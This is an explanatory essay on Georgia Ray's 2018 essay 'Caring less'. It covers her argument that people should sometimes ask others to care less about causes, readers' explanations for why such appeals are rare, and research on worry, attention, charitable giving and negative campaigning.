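# Georgia Ray's "Caring less" (2018): asking people to care less about some causes

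## What does "Caring less" argue?

Georgia Ray, who blogs as eukaryote, published the short essay *Caring less* on Eukaryote Writes Blog on 13 March 2018 and cross-posted it to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and making better decisions. Ray asks why people who want to change what others care about nearly always ask them to care more about something and rarely ask them to care less. A health charity wants more attention for its disease and a campaigner wants more for the climate, but neither mentions what the listener should drop to make room. Ray thinks people should, at least sometimes, say what others should care less about.

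Ray says in *About* that she mainly works on biosecurity and independent research. She has a degree in microbiology and a master's in biodefense, and her interests include infectious disease and deep sea creatures. In *Getting started*, she collects her favourites among her own writings, including a piece on the evolution of trees and a book review about the barriers to making biological weapons. In May 2026, writing on LessWrong as eukaryote, she considered whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship was spreading from person to person.

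The essay refers to effective altruism and existential risk, which many LessWrong readers would already have known about. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members spend a lot of time comparing whole problems, which most charities and donors never do. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and many effective altruists give it very high priority.

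### Avery's forty hours

"Caring less" starts from the premise that people have limited time, money, energy and attention, so they can do only so much caring. Ray gives the example of an imaginary person, Avery, who spends 40 hours a week working at a homeless shelter and much of their free time researching homelessness and lobbying for better policy. Avery then learns about existential risk, decides it is much more important than homelessness, say 100 times more, and manages to switch careers to work on it.

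Avery can put the same working hours elsewhere, which leaves less time for the homeless shelter. Ray calls the idea of Avery working 100 times as hard from then on ridiculous and a good way to burn out.

Some simple arithmetic shows where the gain comes from. Take "100 times as important" to mean that an hour spent on existential risk does as much good as 100 hours spent on homelessness. This is a generous reading, since a problem can be enormously important and still be very hard to make progress on, but it will do for Avery. Count an hour at the shelter as one unit of good, and leave out the evenings of lobbying, to which Ray attaches no number. Then:

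total good = hours on homelessness + 100 × hours on existential risk

| Avery's week | Hours on homelessness | Hours on existential risk | Total good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the shelter | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Stays, and adds five evening hours | 40 | 5 | 540 |
| Moves ten of the 40 hours | 30 | 10 | 1,030 |
| Moves all 40 hours | 0 | 40 | 4,000 |

Moving Avery's whole working week multiplies the good by 100 without any extra work. Getting the same multiple from longer hours alone would take 4,000 hours a week. A week has 168, so even without sleep, Avery could work only about four times as long as before. On these numbers, the evening hours are well worth having, but most of the gain comes from the 40 hours Avery has already committed, which have to be taken from the shelter. Each hour moved gains 100 units and loses one, a real loss that somebody at the shelter will notice.

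Ray regards all this as normal. People's interests change over the years, and old ones get less attention as new ones come in. She thinks the problem is how people talk about it. Society, other people and companies constantly tell us to care more about particular things, which she calls the "one kludgey tool" we have for influencing priorities. Listeners take in some of these appeals, ignore others, and somehow fit the result into the hours they have. She wants people to say "consider caring less" as well, because it describes something they already do and lets them say more accurately what they want.

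(The "one tool" is an exaggeration, and she more or less admits it further on, where she notes that criticism often carries an implicit suggestion to care less about whatever the critic is attacking.)

Avery is a slightly odd example for this purpose, though. Avery heard a care-more message about existential risk, thought it over, and decided to care less about homelessness without being told to. The story illustrates how caring less happens, but it gives no reason to think that this requires a care-less message, meaning an appeal to give some cause less than it now gets.

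Ray's remaining argument is about accuracy, and it's a decent one. Telling Avery only to care more about existential risk leaves open whether the time should come from the shelter, sleep, or seeing friends. If the speaker thinks the time should come from the shelter, they have left out half of their recommendation, and Avery gets no chance to disagree with that half.

### The meeting where everything is crucial

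The omission does more harm in another of Ray's examples, a friend's account of work meetings. People in these meetings only ever say that something is important or crucial, or that it needs more effort. Ray says employees won't work three times harder just because someone has given them more things to focus on, when nobody has told them to focus less on anything.

Ray's point can be extended a little. Suppose a team splits its week evenly among three projects. If a manager says "put more into the first one," the team can guess that the other two should get less time. But if the manager says the same about all three, the team still doesn't know how to divide the week. Avery at least had one new cause and one old one, and could see which should get less. The employees have to guess, and they may well guess differently from one another.

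Ray opens the essay with a picture on the same theme. One LessWrong reader took it to contrast an ideal scenario for caring with a pie, where a bigger slice for one cause leaves less for the others. The reader said the picture drove home the main point, that real caring works like the pie.

### Valuing, feeling and spending

Whether the pie is a good metaphor depends on what "caring" means, and Ray uses the word in at least three ways. Caring about homeless people can mean valuing them, in the sense of believing it matters whether they have somewhere to live. It can also mean feeling something about them, such as pity or anger, or spending time, money, effort or attention on helping them. The essay switches between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph.

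The argument holds for spending time and money. An hour or a dollar that Avery gives to the shelter cannot go to anything else. Attention is less clearly limited, but nobody can read two reports at once.

It does not hold for valuing. A person can decide that malaria, coral reefs and the survival of some small language all matter without deciding that homelessness matters any less. Avery's ratio of 100 to one could come about entirely because existential risk came to matter more to Avery, while homelessness matters as much as before. Ray plainly wants this result. She insists that Avery has not stopped caring about homelessness, and says that Avery cares less about it only "in any meaningful or practical sense". Apart from mindfulness, her suggestions for how to care less also concern conduct: putting fewer resources into a thing, allowing more time for other interests, and stopping to reconsider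 before acting on the old priority.

It is less clear whether feelings draw on a shared, limited stock. In *On caring*, an essay on the blog Minding Our Way, Nate Soares argues that human feelings cannot keep pace with the size of the world's problems. He imagines an internal "care-o-meter" and says that his own can handle about 150 people and goes no higher for billions. He suspects that saving the whole world would feel about as good as saving one life. On this view, Ray is right that Avery can't feel 100 times as strongly about existential risk. But a limit on how strongly Avery can feel about one cause doesn't show that causes compete for the same stock of feeling. Avery may feel as strongly as possible about existential risk and still feel as much as before about people sleeping in doorways. Finding out whether one concern does crowd out another would take experiments, and Ray cites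 none.

Soares also imagines a street fundraiser asking Daniel, a college student, for money to save birds after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel works out that he would gladly give three minutes, or three dollars, to get one bird clean. He multiplies this by the many thousands of birds affected and is horrified to find that he cares about them enough to justify at least two months' hard work or $50,000. Then he thinks about hunger, war and the future of civilisation in the same way, and concludes that he can't spare even the three dollars, because there is too much else to do first. Daniel values the birds more than he had realised but spends nothing on them, so in the practical sense he does not care about them at all.

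The practical sense of caring is not the only real one. In *The importance of what we care about*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1982) described caring as a kind of investment, in which a person stands to lose if the thing they care about goes badly, and directs attention and behaviour accordingly. After the career change, Avery fits only part of this description. News that the shelter was closing would presumably still hurt, although Avery's work no longer involves it. People who hear "care less about the homeless" probably think they are being asked to stop feeling that hurt, but Ray is asking them to stop spending their working week on the cause.

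### Guilt

Ray's second reason for wanting care-less messages is that she finds the constant chorus of "care more" exhausting and thinks it creates a background of guilt and anxiety across society. She would keep some of that, because the world is full of problems that people ought to care about fixing, but nobody can do everything. She wants people to be able to give a cause less of themselves without writing it off completely or thinking they are terrible people, and she suspects this would make society more relaxed and give it more slack.

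Ray doesn't spell out how the guilt arises, but the limit on hours suggests a way. Suppose eight causes each make a decent case for ten hours of somebody's week. Together they come to 80 hours, so a person with ten to spare will fall 70 short whatever they do. If each appeal mentions only its own cause, that person feels guilty about each one separately, though their only problem is a lack of time.

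One reviewer raised a good objection to this in LessWrong's 2018 Review, the forum's first retrospective on a year of its posts, held in 2019 and 2020. The reviewer liked "Caring less" and had found it useful, but thought that Ray too readily assumed the guilt. Perhaps most people are quite good at not feeling guilty. Scrupulous effective altruists would be the exceptions, and Ray may have assumed that everyone else's mind works like the minds around her. The suggestion also reverses part of her account. If people can ignore an appeal to care more without much harm to themselves, that would help explain why there are so many such appeals.

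Alice, another of Soares's fictional characters, fits this picture fairly well, though she does briefly feel guilty. She is a software engineer in Seattle who passes Doctors Without Borders fundraisers on the street about once a month and usually avoids eye contact. One month they corner her, and she gives them $20 out of some mixture of guilt, social pressure and altruism. The next month she avoids eye contact again.

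Not everyone who takes such appeals seriously suffers from them. In *On 'On Caring'*, a LessWrong member replying to Soares called his essay moving and explained that the world's problems trouble some people less than others. The same member thinks it is fine to give only occasionally, since a person could also spend a lifetime on mathematics, novels or music and never exhaust any of them.

Nobody in this exchange has figures, so the disagreement depends on whose acquaintances are more typical. The reviewer is probably right that Ray's claim is too broad to describe society as a whole, but it may still fairly describe a scrupulous minority who were well represented among her first readers. Even Soares, who wants people to do much more for the world, writes that guilt doesn't seem like a good long-term motivator.

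The argument about hours holds either way, because Avery would have only 40 to allocate even if perfectly cheerful. But if most people are unaffected by appeals to care more, they may also be unaffected by the appeals to care less that Ray recommends, and then a shortage of those appeals matters little.

### How much Ray claims

"Caring less" discusses very few actual causes. Avery's judgement about existential risk is hypothetical, and Ray doesn't defend the figure of 100 or tell anybody else to leave a homeless shelter. She suggests less care for only one charitable cause, pets. She reproduces an image from Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, and reads it as an implicit request to care more about farm animals and less about pets. She says this seems a correct message for effective altruists to send.

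The essay also contains no data. Ray did not count how often people say "care more" and "care less", or test either message on anyone. She does not claim that people care too much overall, or ask anyone to stop saying "care more". Much of the second half lists possible reasons why care-less messages are so rare, several of which she doubts even as she suggests them. She allows that such messages may not work very well, but she would still like to see people try a few.

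## Why do advocates so rarely ask people to care less?

Ray suggests seven reasons on Eukaryote Writes Blog. Many of her readers thought she had missed the main one, though they disagreed about what it was.

### Ray's own list

Ray's first explanation is that brains form connections easily but, unlike computers, can't erase them. A person can learn a fact by drilling it with notecards, but can only unlearn it by not using it. On this view, caring less is harder than caring more. That may be true of feelings and beliefs, but it matters less for how people spend their time, since Avery can spend Tuesday on something else without unlearning anything about homelessness.

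Asking people to care less may not occur to many advocates, and this may be more of an obstacle than how their listeners think. In the problem-solving experiments in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, people were more likely to consider adding features than removing them, even when removing them was more efficient. When Fillon and colleagues repeated the work in 2022, their participants came up with 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for taking something away, according to FORRT's entry of the same title in an atlas of replications.

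Ray also thinks it isn't obvious how to care less about something, although she wonders whether that is just a gap in our culture. One LessWrong reader suggested limiting work in progress by labeling any task outside the current plan "bullshit", silently and with feeling. The label applies only to this person, this task and this moment, so the cause may still be excellent, and the same task may be the top priority 30 seconds later.

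Ray also suspects that people hear "care more about this" as sharing a point of view, and "care less about that" as claiming to understand their priorities better than they do. She doesn't think the difference is real, since "care more" can be just as presumptuous and "care less" can be friendly advice, which she says she could often use herself.

Ray writes that people who treat a concern as a cherished part of their identity may get defensive when someone asks them to care about it less. But people can also be relieved to hear that they needn't worry about something. She guesses that the reaction depends on whether the person sees the concern as a gift or a burden, but says she isn't sure.

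Ray briefly suggests two more reasons. "Care more about X" is more exciting, so people are more likely to remember it and pass it on. (A commenter on the blog, notpeerreviewed, added that talking about a thing may itself draw attention to it.) Care-less messages might also be dangerous, if they take away people's motivation and leave them apathetic. Ray replies that someone who drops one major concern can take up another, and that "care more" messages can also radically change a person's values. She accepts that other people can put hostile ideas into your head without permission, but says this is just part of communication.

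Ray's last suggestion is that we already ask people to care less sometimes. Buddhism has a lot to say about giving up attachment and desire. Self-help writers tell people not to worry about what others think, though they rarely explain how to stop, and critics imply that their target deserves less attention. These examples show where such messages occur, though not why they are rare. Buddhists and self-help writers see attachment and fear of other people's opinions as burdens, and hardly anybody campaigns for either, whereas people do campaign for homeless shelters.

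### How the speaker looks

Several readers favoured signalling as the explanation, meaning that people say things partly to show their character or loyalties. One reader called this the simplest and best explanation by far, and credited the style of reasoning to the economist Robin Hanson. Asking people to care less makes the speaker look heartless, and it is hard to build a movement or an alliance around it. The same reader added that if people avoid caring less mainly because it looks bad, anyone who does it quietly should find easy gains. The candidates for caring less included recycling, the news, rare tragedies that kill few people, and answering emails.

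There is decent evidence that weighing good causes against each other does some harm to people's reputations. Across seven studies in *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025), participants judged donors who deliberate about cost-effectiveness less moral and less desirable as social partners than donors who empathise with the recipients. People also predicted this judgment accurately. When the researchers made reputation salient, participants became more likely to give to causes that evoked more empathy but did less good per dollar. *The costs of being consequentialist* similarly warns that effective altruists, who would send money to fight malaria abroad before funding a local centre for the elderly, may have trouble with how others see them.

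None of these donors told anyone else to care less, so the studies test only part of the explanation. But if donors seem cold when they choose carefully, they would presumably seem colder if they told other people to abandon their choices.

A reviewer in the 2018 Review put more weight on status. People who say "care more about X" usually have strong opinions about X and some status that depends on it, so they are claiming status for themselves. Saying "care less about Y" attacks someone else's status and identity, often the listener's. This is close to Ray's point about defensiveness. Unlike the point about heartlessness, it doesn't depend on an audience, since an attack on what a person holds dear can hurt just as much in private.

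Another reader thought that singling out one thing to care less about suggests actual hostility to it. This reader was watching the World Cup with coworkers in a year when the United States hadn't qualified, and when asked which team to cheer for, said "I just hope it's not Russia". A Russian coworker overheard and was upset. The reader thought that cheering for whichever team was playing Russia would have upset nobody, although it amounts to nearly the same preference. People could care less about so many things that a listener who hears one of them named will wonder what the speaker has against it.

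### "I've been really busy"

Another explanation is that people tend to forgive someone who neglects an old commitment because of a new one, but are less forgiving if the same person announces a decision to care less. One LessWrong reader gave the example of friendship, where "I've been really busy" is a fairly acceptable excuse and "I chose to care less about you" is not. Someone who only wants to see less of a friend can therefore avoid some blame by taking on a new commitment. The reader added that people often give themselves the same excuses they give others.

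If this is right, advocates who ask people to care more also give them an excuse for whatever they drop, and people lose that excuse when advocates ask them to care less.

Being busy is a fairly poor excuse, however. Donnelly and Whillans, in *How to decline an invitation without hurting a relationship*, describe six experiments that compared "I don't have time" with "I don't have money". They asked 207 people to recall an acquaintance who had turned them down for one of these reasons, and asked 132 people planning weddings about the guests who had declined. Both groups trusted people who blamed time less than people who blamed money, and felt less close to them. This seems to be because people think others have control over their time and can find some if they want to. Participants also trusted people who said they lacked the time to be more charitable less than people who said they lacked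 the money. Mahony (2023) reports a similar pattern in experiments by Janina Steinmetz of Bayes Business School, in which people who blamed a lack of time for breaking a resolution seemed to have less self-control than those who blamed a lack of money.

This weakens the example more than the explanation. Both sets of experiments compare excuses about time with excuses about money, but testing the reader's claim requires comparing "I was busy" with a frank "I preferred something else". A weak excuse may still be much better than none. If listeners dislike the time excuse because they detect a choice behind it, they would probably dislike an open choice even more.

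Some evidence suggests that people also use such excuses on themselves. The American Marketing Association's *Didn’t "Have" Time or Didn’t "Make" Time?* summarises nine experiments in which people who had failed at a goal described the failure in one of two ways. Those who said they "didn't make time" felt more in control of their time and were more motivated to try again than those who said they "didn't have time". In one field study, 51% of the first group completed a real-world goal within a week, compared with 39% of the second. People are less inclined to choose the franker wording unprompted after a failure, roughly as the LessWrong reader would expect.

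The distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect seems to explain little here. People often judge a harm more leniently when it is a side effect of doing good than when it is the means, and a care-more message leaves the shelter's loss as a side effect. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants and found this difference, but it depended almost entirely on whether the harm involved personal contact, such as pushing somebody. Telling a stranger to care less about a shelter involves no such contact. In one pair of stories without pushing, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless something on a side track stops it. A man's body stops it in one version and a boulder behind him stops it in the other, though he dies either way. Two of the four studies that Feltz and May compare found more approval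 for the boulder version (72% against 56% in one of them), and the other two found no difference. Feltz and May also left out judgements of blame, and people say they were busy to avoid blame.

### Where the freed hours go

The explanations so far concern the offence or blame that can come from asking people to care less. Benquo, a commenter on Eukaryote Writes Blog, asked what the person asking would gain even if nobody took offence.

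Benquo treats a recommendation as an attempt to move resources. If the sender belongs to a coalition that backs certain causes, asking people to care more about one of those causes benefits only the coalition. Asking them to care less about an outside cause frees resources, but only some of those resources go to the coalition. Benquo calls this the dilution effect. Because of it, senders who tell only the truth, but can choose which truths to tell, will often prefer "care more" when the two messages are about equally effective.

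Another reader found this hard to parse and wanted something more concrete. Benquo gives no figures, so the ones here are purely an illustration. Take a community with 100 hours a week to give, and assume that freed hours spread over the remaining causes in proportion to the hours each already has. Then:

sender's gain = hours freed × sender's hours ÷ (sender's hours + everything else)

Suppose people spend 20 hours on the sender's causes, 30 on the target and 50 on everything else. If a care-less message takes 10 hours off the target, and the other causes gain those hours in proportion to what they already get, the sender's causes gain 10 × 20 ÷ 70, or about 2.9 hours. A care-more message that brings in 10 hours from outside gives the sender's causes all 10. To match that, the care-less message would have to free 35 hours, which is more than the target has.

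This problem can affect impartial senders as well as the selfish ones with differing preferences that Benquo describes. Suppose the sender's cause really is 100 times as good per hour as everything else, as existential risk was for Avery. Moving 10 hours directly to it gains 990 units of good. Freeing 10 hours from the target gains only about 283, because most of those hours end up on causes no better than the one they left. A sender who thought the target was unusually bad and everything else was about equally good would not have this reason to prefer "care more".

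Benquo adds two cases in which "care more" mostly stops working because nearly every hour already belongs to a cause with defenders. In the first, a dominant coalition has a strong incentive to shut down small rivals as they appear, and Benquo suggests monotheism as a comparison. In the second, the small coalitions share an incentive to attack the largest one. In the table, the dominant sender persuades people to take a fifth off its target, and a small sender persuades them to take off a tenth.

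| Sender | Sender's hours | Target's hours | Everything else | Hours freed | Sender gains | Sender grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling | 20 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 2.9 | 14% |
| Dominant | 70 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0.74 | 1% |
| Small | 5 | 70 | 25 | 7 | 1.2 | 23% |

The dominant sender keeps about 74% of the hours it frees, so it loses little to dilution, but a target with five hours has few to give up. The small sender grows by 23%, but it keeps only one freed hour in six, the worst rate of the three. Asking people to care less about the dominant cause makes sense for it only because, as Benquo assumes, "care more" has stopped working. Every other small cause also grows by 23%, even if it stays quiet, so each has a reason to let another one do the asking.

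One reader reached a similar conclusion by thinking about audiences. People mostly read writers who broadly share their values (85% of the time, by this reader's optimistic guess). Writers therefore have little reason to oppose the causes their readers love, and asking those readers to care less could help only indirectly, by freeing effort for causes the writers prefer. The reader had a friend who turned out for at least eight causes, including gun control, Pride, abortion rights and her church. If someone talked her out of gun control, her effort would be spread across the others.

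This reader thought effective altruists were unusual because they weigh only a few causes. If the friend divided her time equally among eight causes, each of the other seven would get about 14% of the time she took from gun control. Someone choosing among three causes would give half of that time to each of the other two. An effective altruist who argues against one cause can therefore reasonably guess which others will benefit.

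Politics offers a better test than charity because researchers can count the attacks. In *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, Gandhi, Iorio and Urban studied television ads in American primaries for governor, Senate and House. They argue, much as Benquo does, that attacking one rival also helps any other rivals. Ads in two-candidate races were more than twice as likely to be negative as ads in races with more candidates. With five or more serious candidates, pure attack ads almost disappeared.

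Perhaps candidates in a crowded primary just don't want to make several enemies in their own party. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues looked at races with two or three serious candidates after someone had already attacked. An opponent responded with a negative ad in 51% of the two-candidate races but only 21% of the three-candidate ones. The pattern held when they accounted for incumbents, close contests and the timing of ads. Nobody assigns candidates to races at random, so some other difference between large and small fields could still be responsible.

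Advertising offers a rough parallel. Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues estimated in *Push-Me Pull-You* that when a maker of over-the-counter painkillers criticizes a named competitor in its ads, the competitor loses more than the advertiser gains.

### Telling the explanations apart

Paired messages, which ask people to care less about one thing and more about another, don't help much in deciding between the signalling and dilution explanations. The reader who favoured signalling thought such messages were perfectly fine. Pairing also tells people where to put the freed hours, which would reduce dilution. If paired appeals turned out to be common and successful, either explanation could account for it.

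Removing the third party is more informative. With only two options, an attack can't send support to a third, so dilution gives the sender no reason to hold back. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, ran this comparison with 2,971 Italian survey respondents and an invented mayoral election. In a two-man race, 54% preferred the challenger when he campaigned positively. This fell to 46% when he calmly attacked the incumbent, and to 32.5% when he shouted and pounded the table. The support he lost went to the incumbent, and dilution can't explain this backlash against the attacker.

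When the challenger made the calm attack, the share of a third candidate who attacked nobody rose from 35.9% to 53%, while the challenger's fell from 29.4% to 17%. The incumbent's share hardly changed. This resembles dilution, but most of the votes came from the attacker, not his target. Galasso and colleagues also ran a field experiment in a real mayoral race in Cava de' Tirreni, in southern Italy, where volunteers for one challenger delivered positive messages in some precincts and attacks on the incumbent in others. The uninvolved challenger gained 3.7 percentage points in the precincts that received the attacks. The attacker's and the incumbent's shares showed no clear change, though with only 36 precincts, the experiment could easily have missed one.

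Backlash can't fully explain why advocates so rarely ask people to care less either, because American politicians attack each other constantly. Gandhi and colleagues cite a figure of 80% for negative advertisements in the state and federal elections of November 2010, whereas only 29% of the ads in the primaries they studied contained any attack. Dilution could explain the difference, since general elections are mostly between two candidates, but so could shared values, since those candidates also face voters from the other party. Comparing primaries with different numbers of candidates separates the two explanations better, because the audience belongs largely to one party however many candidates are running.

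Who delivers the attack matters as well. Galasso and colleagues note that American candidates have increasingly left it to independent groups since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 lifted restrictions on outside advertising, and that attacks by such groups seem to provoke less backlash. Dilution gives no reason for this, since the votes scatter in the same way whoever pays for the ad. Signalling does, because the candidate's name is no longer on the insult. (Voters may also simply find outsiders more credible.)

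Researchers could run an experiment on causes instead of candidates by asking people to write appeals to a group of donors and paying each writer according to how much their own cause receives. Some writers would face one rival cause and others seven, and some would sign their appeals while others stayed anonymous. Dilution would predict more "care less" appeals when there is only one rival, and signalling would predict more when writers are anonymous. Reminding some writers that cutting something is also an option would show how many had just not thought of it, and giving some an audience devoted to the rival cause would test the explanation about shared values. To test Ray's point about brains, researchers would need to check whether donors who privately agreed to care less about something were still giving it the same hours a month later.

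## Does caring more about one thing mean caring less about another?

One LessWrong reader doubted Ray's premise and didn't expect everyone to agree that "one can only care a fixed total amount about things", since talk about caring is mostly about intentions and image. But if you ask people to put more money or time into something, they will soon want to know what to stop doing. The reader advised caring less about caring and putting more energy into doing.

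Ray's premise combines two claims that researchers can test separately. The first is that people who come to care more about one cause care less about others. The second is that people who come to care less about one cause care more about something else. Ray relies on the second to answer the worry that asking people to care less might leave them apathetic. Either claim could be true of the time people spend on causes but false of how strongly they feel about them.

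### Worry

Psychologists call the first claim, applied to worry, the finite pool of worry. The idea is that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. It resembles Linville and Fischer's "renewable resources" model of 1991, in which people have limited emotional capacity and so prefer to spread emotional events out over time. (If the capacity refills between events, it limits how much people can worry at once, but not how much they can worry in a year.)

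The psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. She was among those who linked the 2008 recession to lower concern about the climate (Weber 2010, *What shapes perceptions of climate change?*).

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much tougher test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

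These questions are about how serious a problem is, which is closer to valuing than to worrying, so they could miss a fall in worry. News of youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires between the two surveys could also have hidden a fall, although views changed no differently among people who had heard of these events than among people who hadn't.

Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about their worries. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they did not become less worried about climate change. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses and reported that worry about climate change and terrorism rose. People whose worry about COVID-19 increased also tended to worry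 more about the climate, which the poster sums up as "worry begets worry". Some respondents thought the two threats were related, but this didn't fully explain the pattern.

War seems to have a similar effect. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023. Just over half rated the war's impact on their lives at ten, the maximum. Of these, 56% were highly concerned about suffering bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who rated the impact at five or below. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the group that rated it at ten had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low concern.

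This is weaker evidence than the British survey, because Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed each person only once and had no answers from before the war. People who rate one worry highly may just tend to rate others highly too. A larger European survey collected answers before and after the war began. According to *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 EU member states between January 2022 and that autumn. But the summer in between may have contributed, since hot weather can also raise climate worry.

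Some results fit the hypothesis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and a European experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with mentioning the climate alone. But Rinscheid and Koos found in a German experiment with 5,438 people that the war's economic effects did not reduce people's willingness to act (*War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*).

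People also seem to have little trouble naming several urgent problems at once. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge* (2026) reports that people across 33 markets placed war, climate change and extreme poverty in the top tier of urgency. But survey respondents can call everything urgent without giving anything up, much like people in the meetings Ray's friend described.

### Existential risk and present harms

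The closest test to Avery's case concerns artificial intelligence. Some critics say that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how great their impact would be.

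The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. If anything, those ratings rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

One result was in the critics' favour. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment with 4,800 new participants and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within what chance could produce.

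Together, the experiments are decent evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence of what years of such headlines might do. Unlike Avery, the participants didn't have to choose and could rate both risks highly.

So people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry to divide among threats. There may be some upper limit to how much a person can worry, but in most of these studies a large new threat left old worries about the same, and sometimes increased them.

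### Attention

Attention seems to be more limited. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in March 2019 to February 2020 to 0.064% in March to August 2020. A topic's share can fall just because people post more about other things, but that would explain the whole drop only if the total number of tweets had more than doubled.

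Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) checked this directly in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, using data on every link Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Links about climate change made up 0.25% of the total on a typical day before late March 2020, and 0.05% from then until early August. The absolute number of climate links fell in much the same way, so the percentage didn't drop simply because people were also sharing new articles about the virus.

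*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* describes a similar pattern on Twitter through 2021. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, even though Twitter had more daily users than before the pandemic. The paper treats this as support for the finite pool of worry, but tweet counts measure what people talk about, which may differ from what they worry about. Sisco and colleagues measured both attention and worry, and found that attention to climate change fell while worry about it did not.

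A new topic doesn't draw attention away from every other topic. In the tweets and news articles that Sisco and colleagues collected, attention to unemployment and the economy rose along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was also an economic story. Attention to climate change and terrorism, which had no such connection, fell.

Part of the limit may also come from newsrooms. Spisak and colleagues point out that if editors publish fewer climate stories, readers have fewer to share. A campaigner who loses a front page to a pandemic is worse off either way, but that doesn't show that each reader had only a limited amount of attention to give.

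For attention, then, Ray's premise holds fairly well when two causes are unrelated, and less well when one story leads into the other.

### Money

Charities often worry that a successful appeal takes money from other charities. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, tested this with records from UK charity accounts, which donors pay into and then give from. The records cover 107,559 donors and more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. In that time the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella group of thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

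In the first five weeks of an appeal, weekly donations to the committee and its members were 381% above their usual level. Donations to all other charities rose by 10%. In the next five weeks the other charities received less than usual, and over the full 20 weeks their total was no higher or lower than usual. Total giving over the whole period rose by almost 7%. The published version of *Lift and Shift* (2022) also reports that the appeals brought some gifts to other charities forward but didn't reduce them overall.

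Health charities were an exception, receiving about 5% less over the 20 weeks, so the total for "other charities" can hide losses at some of them. National telethons seem to have been better for other charities, which gained in the first weeks and didn't lose the money later.

It isn't clear why the other charities gained at first. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith suggested that disaster appeals remind people about giving in general. The 2017 paper had argued against this explanation because only people who gave to at least one of the disaster appeals increased their other gifts. Perhaps the appeals remind only the people they reach.

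None of this means that the causes don't compete. Scharf and colleagues model donors as people who get a "warm glow", or personal satisfaction, from their own gifts. An appeal makes each pound given to the disaster produce more of it. In the simplest version of their model, for each 1% increase in warm glow per pound:

% change in giving to other charities = disaster charities' share of giving × (γ − σ)

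Here γ is how strongly donors respond when warm glow in general gets cheaper (taken as a positive number), and σ is how readily they swap one kind of warm glow for another. The response measured by γ raises total giving, while the swapping measured by σ moves money towards the disaster. If γ and σ are equal, other charities receive what they did before, even though donors regard the two kinds of gift as substitutes. Scharf and colleagues infer that donors do regard them as substitutes from the early rise and later fall in other donations.

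A household budget is limited, but the part of it that goes to charity can grow. Donors in these accounts gave an average of £1,478 a year, or about £570 in 20 weeks, so the extra 7% was about £40. To give that much more, they may have spent less on themselves, saved less, or used money already in the account.

These donors were also unusually generous, with more than half among the top tenth of UK donors. A disaster appeal asks for a one-off gift, but someone who decides, like Avery, that one cause is far more important than another may also change their standing orders. The safest conclusion is that an appeal for one charity need not reduce donations to other charities overall, though it can slightly reduce donations to some of them.

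### Working hours

The findings on worry don't affect Ray's argument about time. The British respondents who thought climate change was as serious as ever in June 2020 still couldn't spend the same hour both campaigning about it and sewing masks.

As with money, though, people can find time for a new cause by cutting back on things other than their old causes. Someone who volunteers for two hours a month could give another two hours to a second cause by giving up one evening of television. Avery and the employees with three "crucial" projects don't have that spare time. Ray's premise is therefore most accurate for people who have little time left to give, who are probably also the most likely to feel guilty about it.

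### When people stop caring

There is much less evidence for the second claim, that when people care less about one cause, they care more about others. Nobody seems to have asked a random group of people to care less about a cause and then tracked how they spent their time and money or how they felt. A reviewer in the 2018 Review thought one of the most useful ways to follow up Ray's essay would be to observe what happens to people who receive messages asking them to care less.

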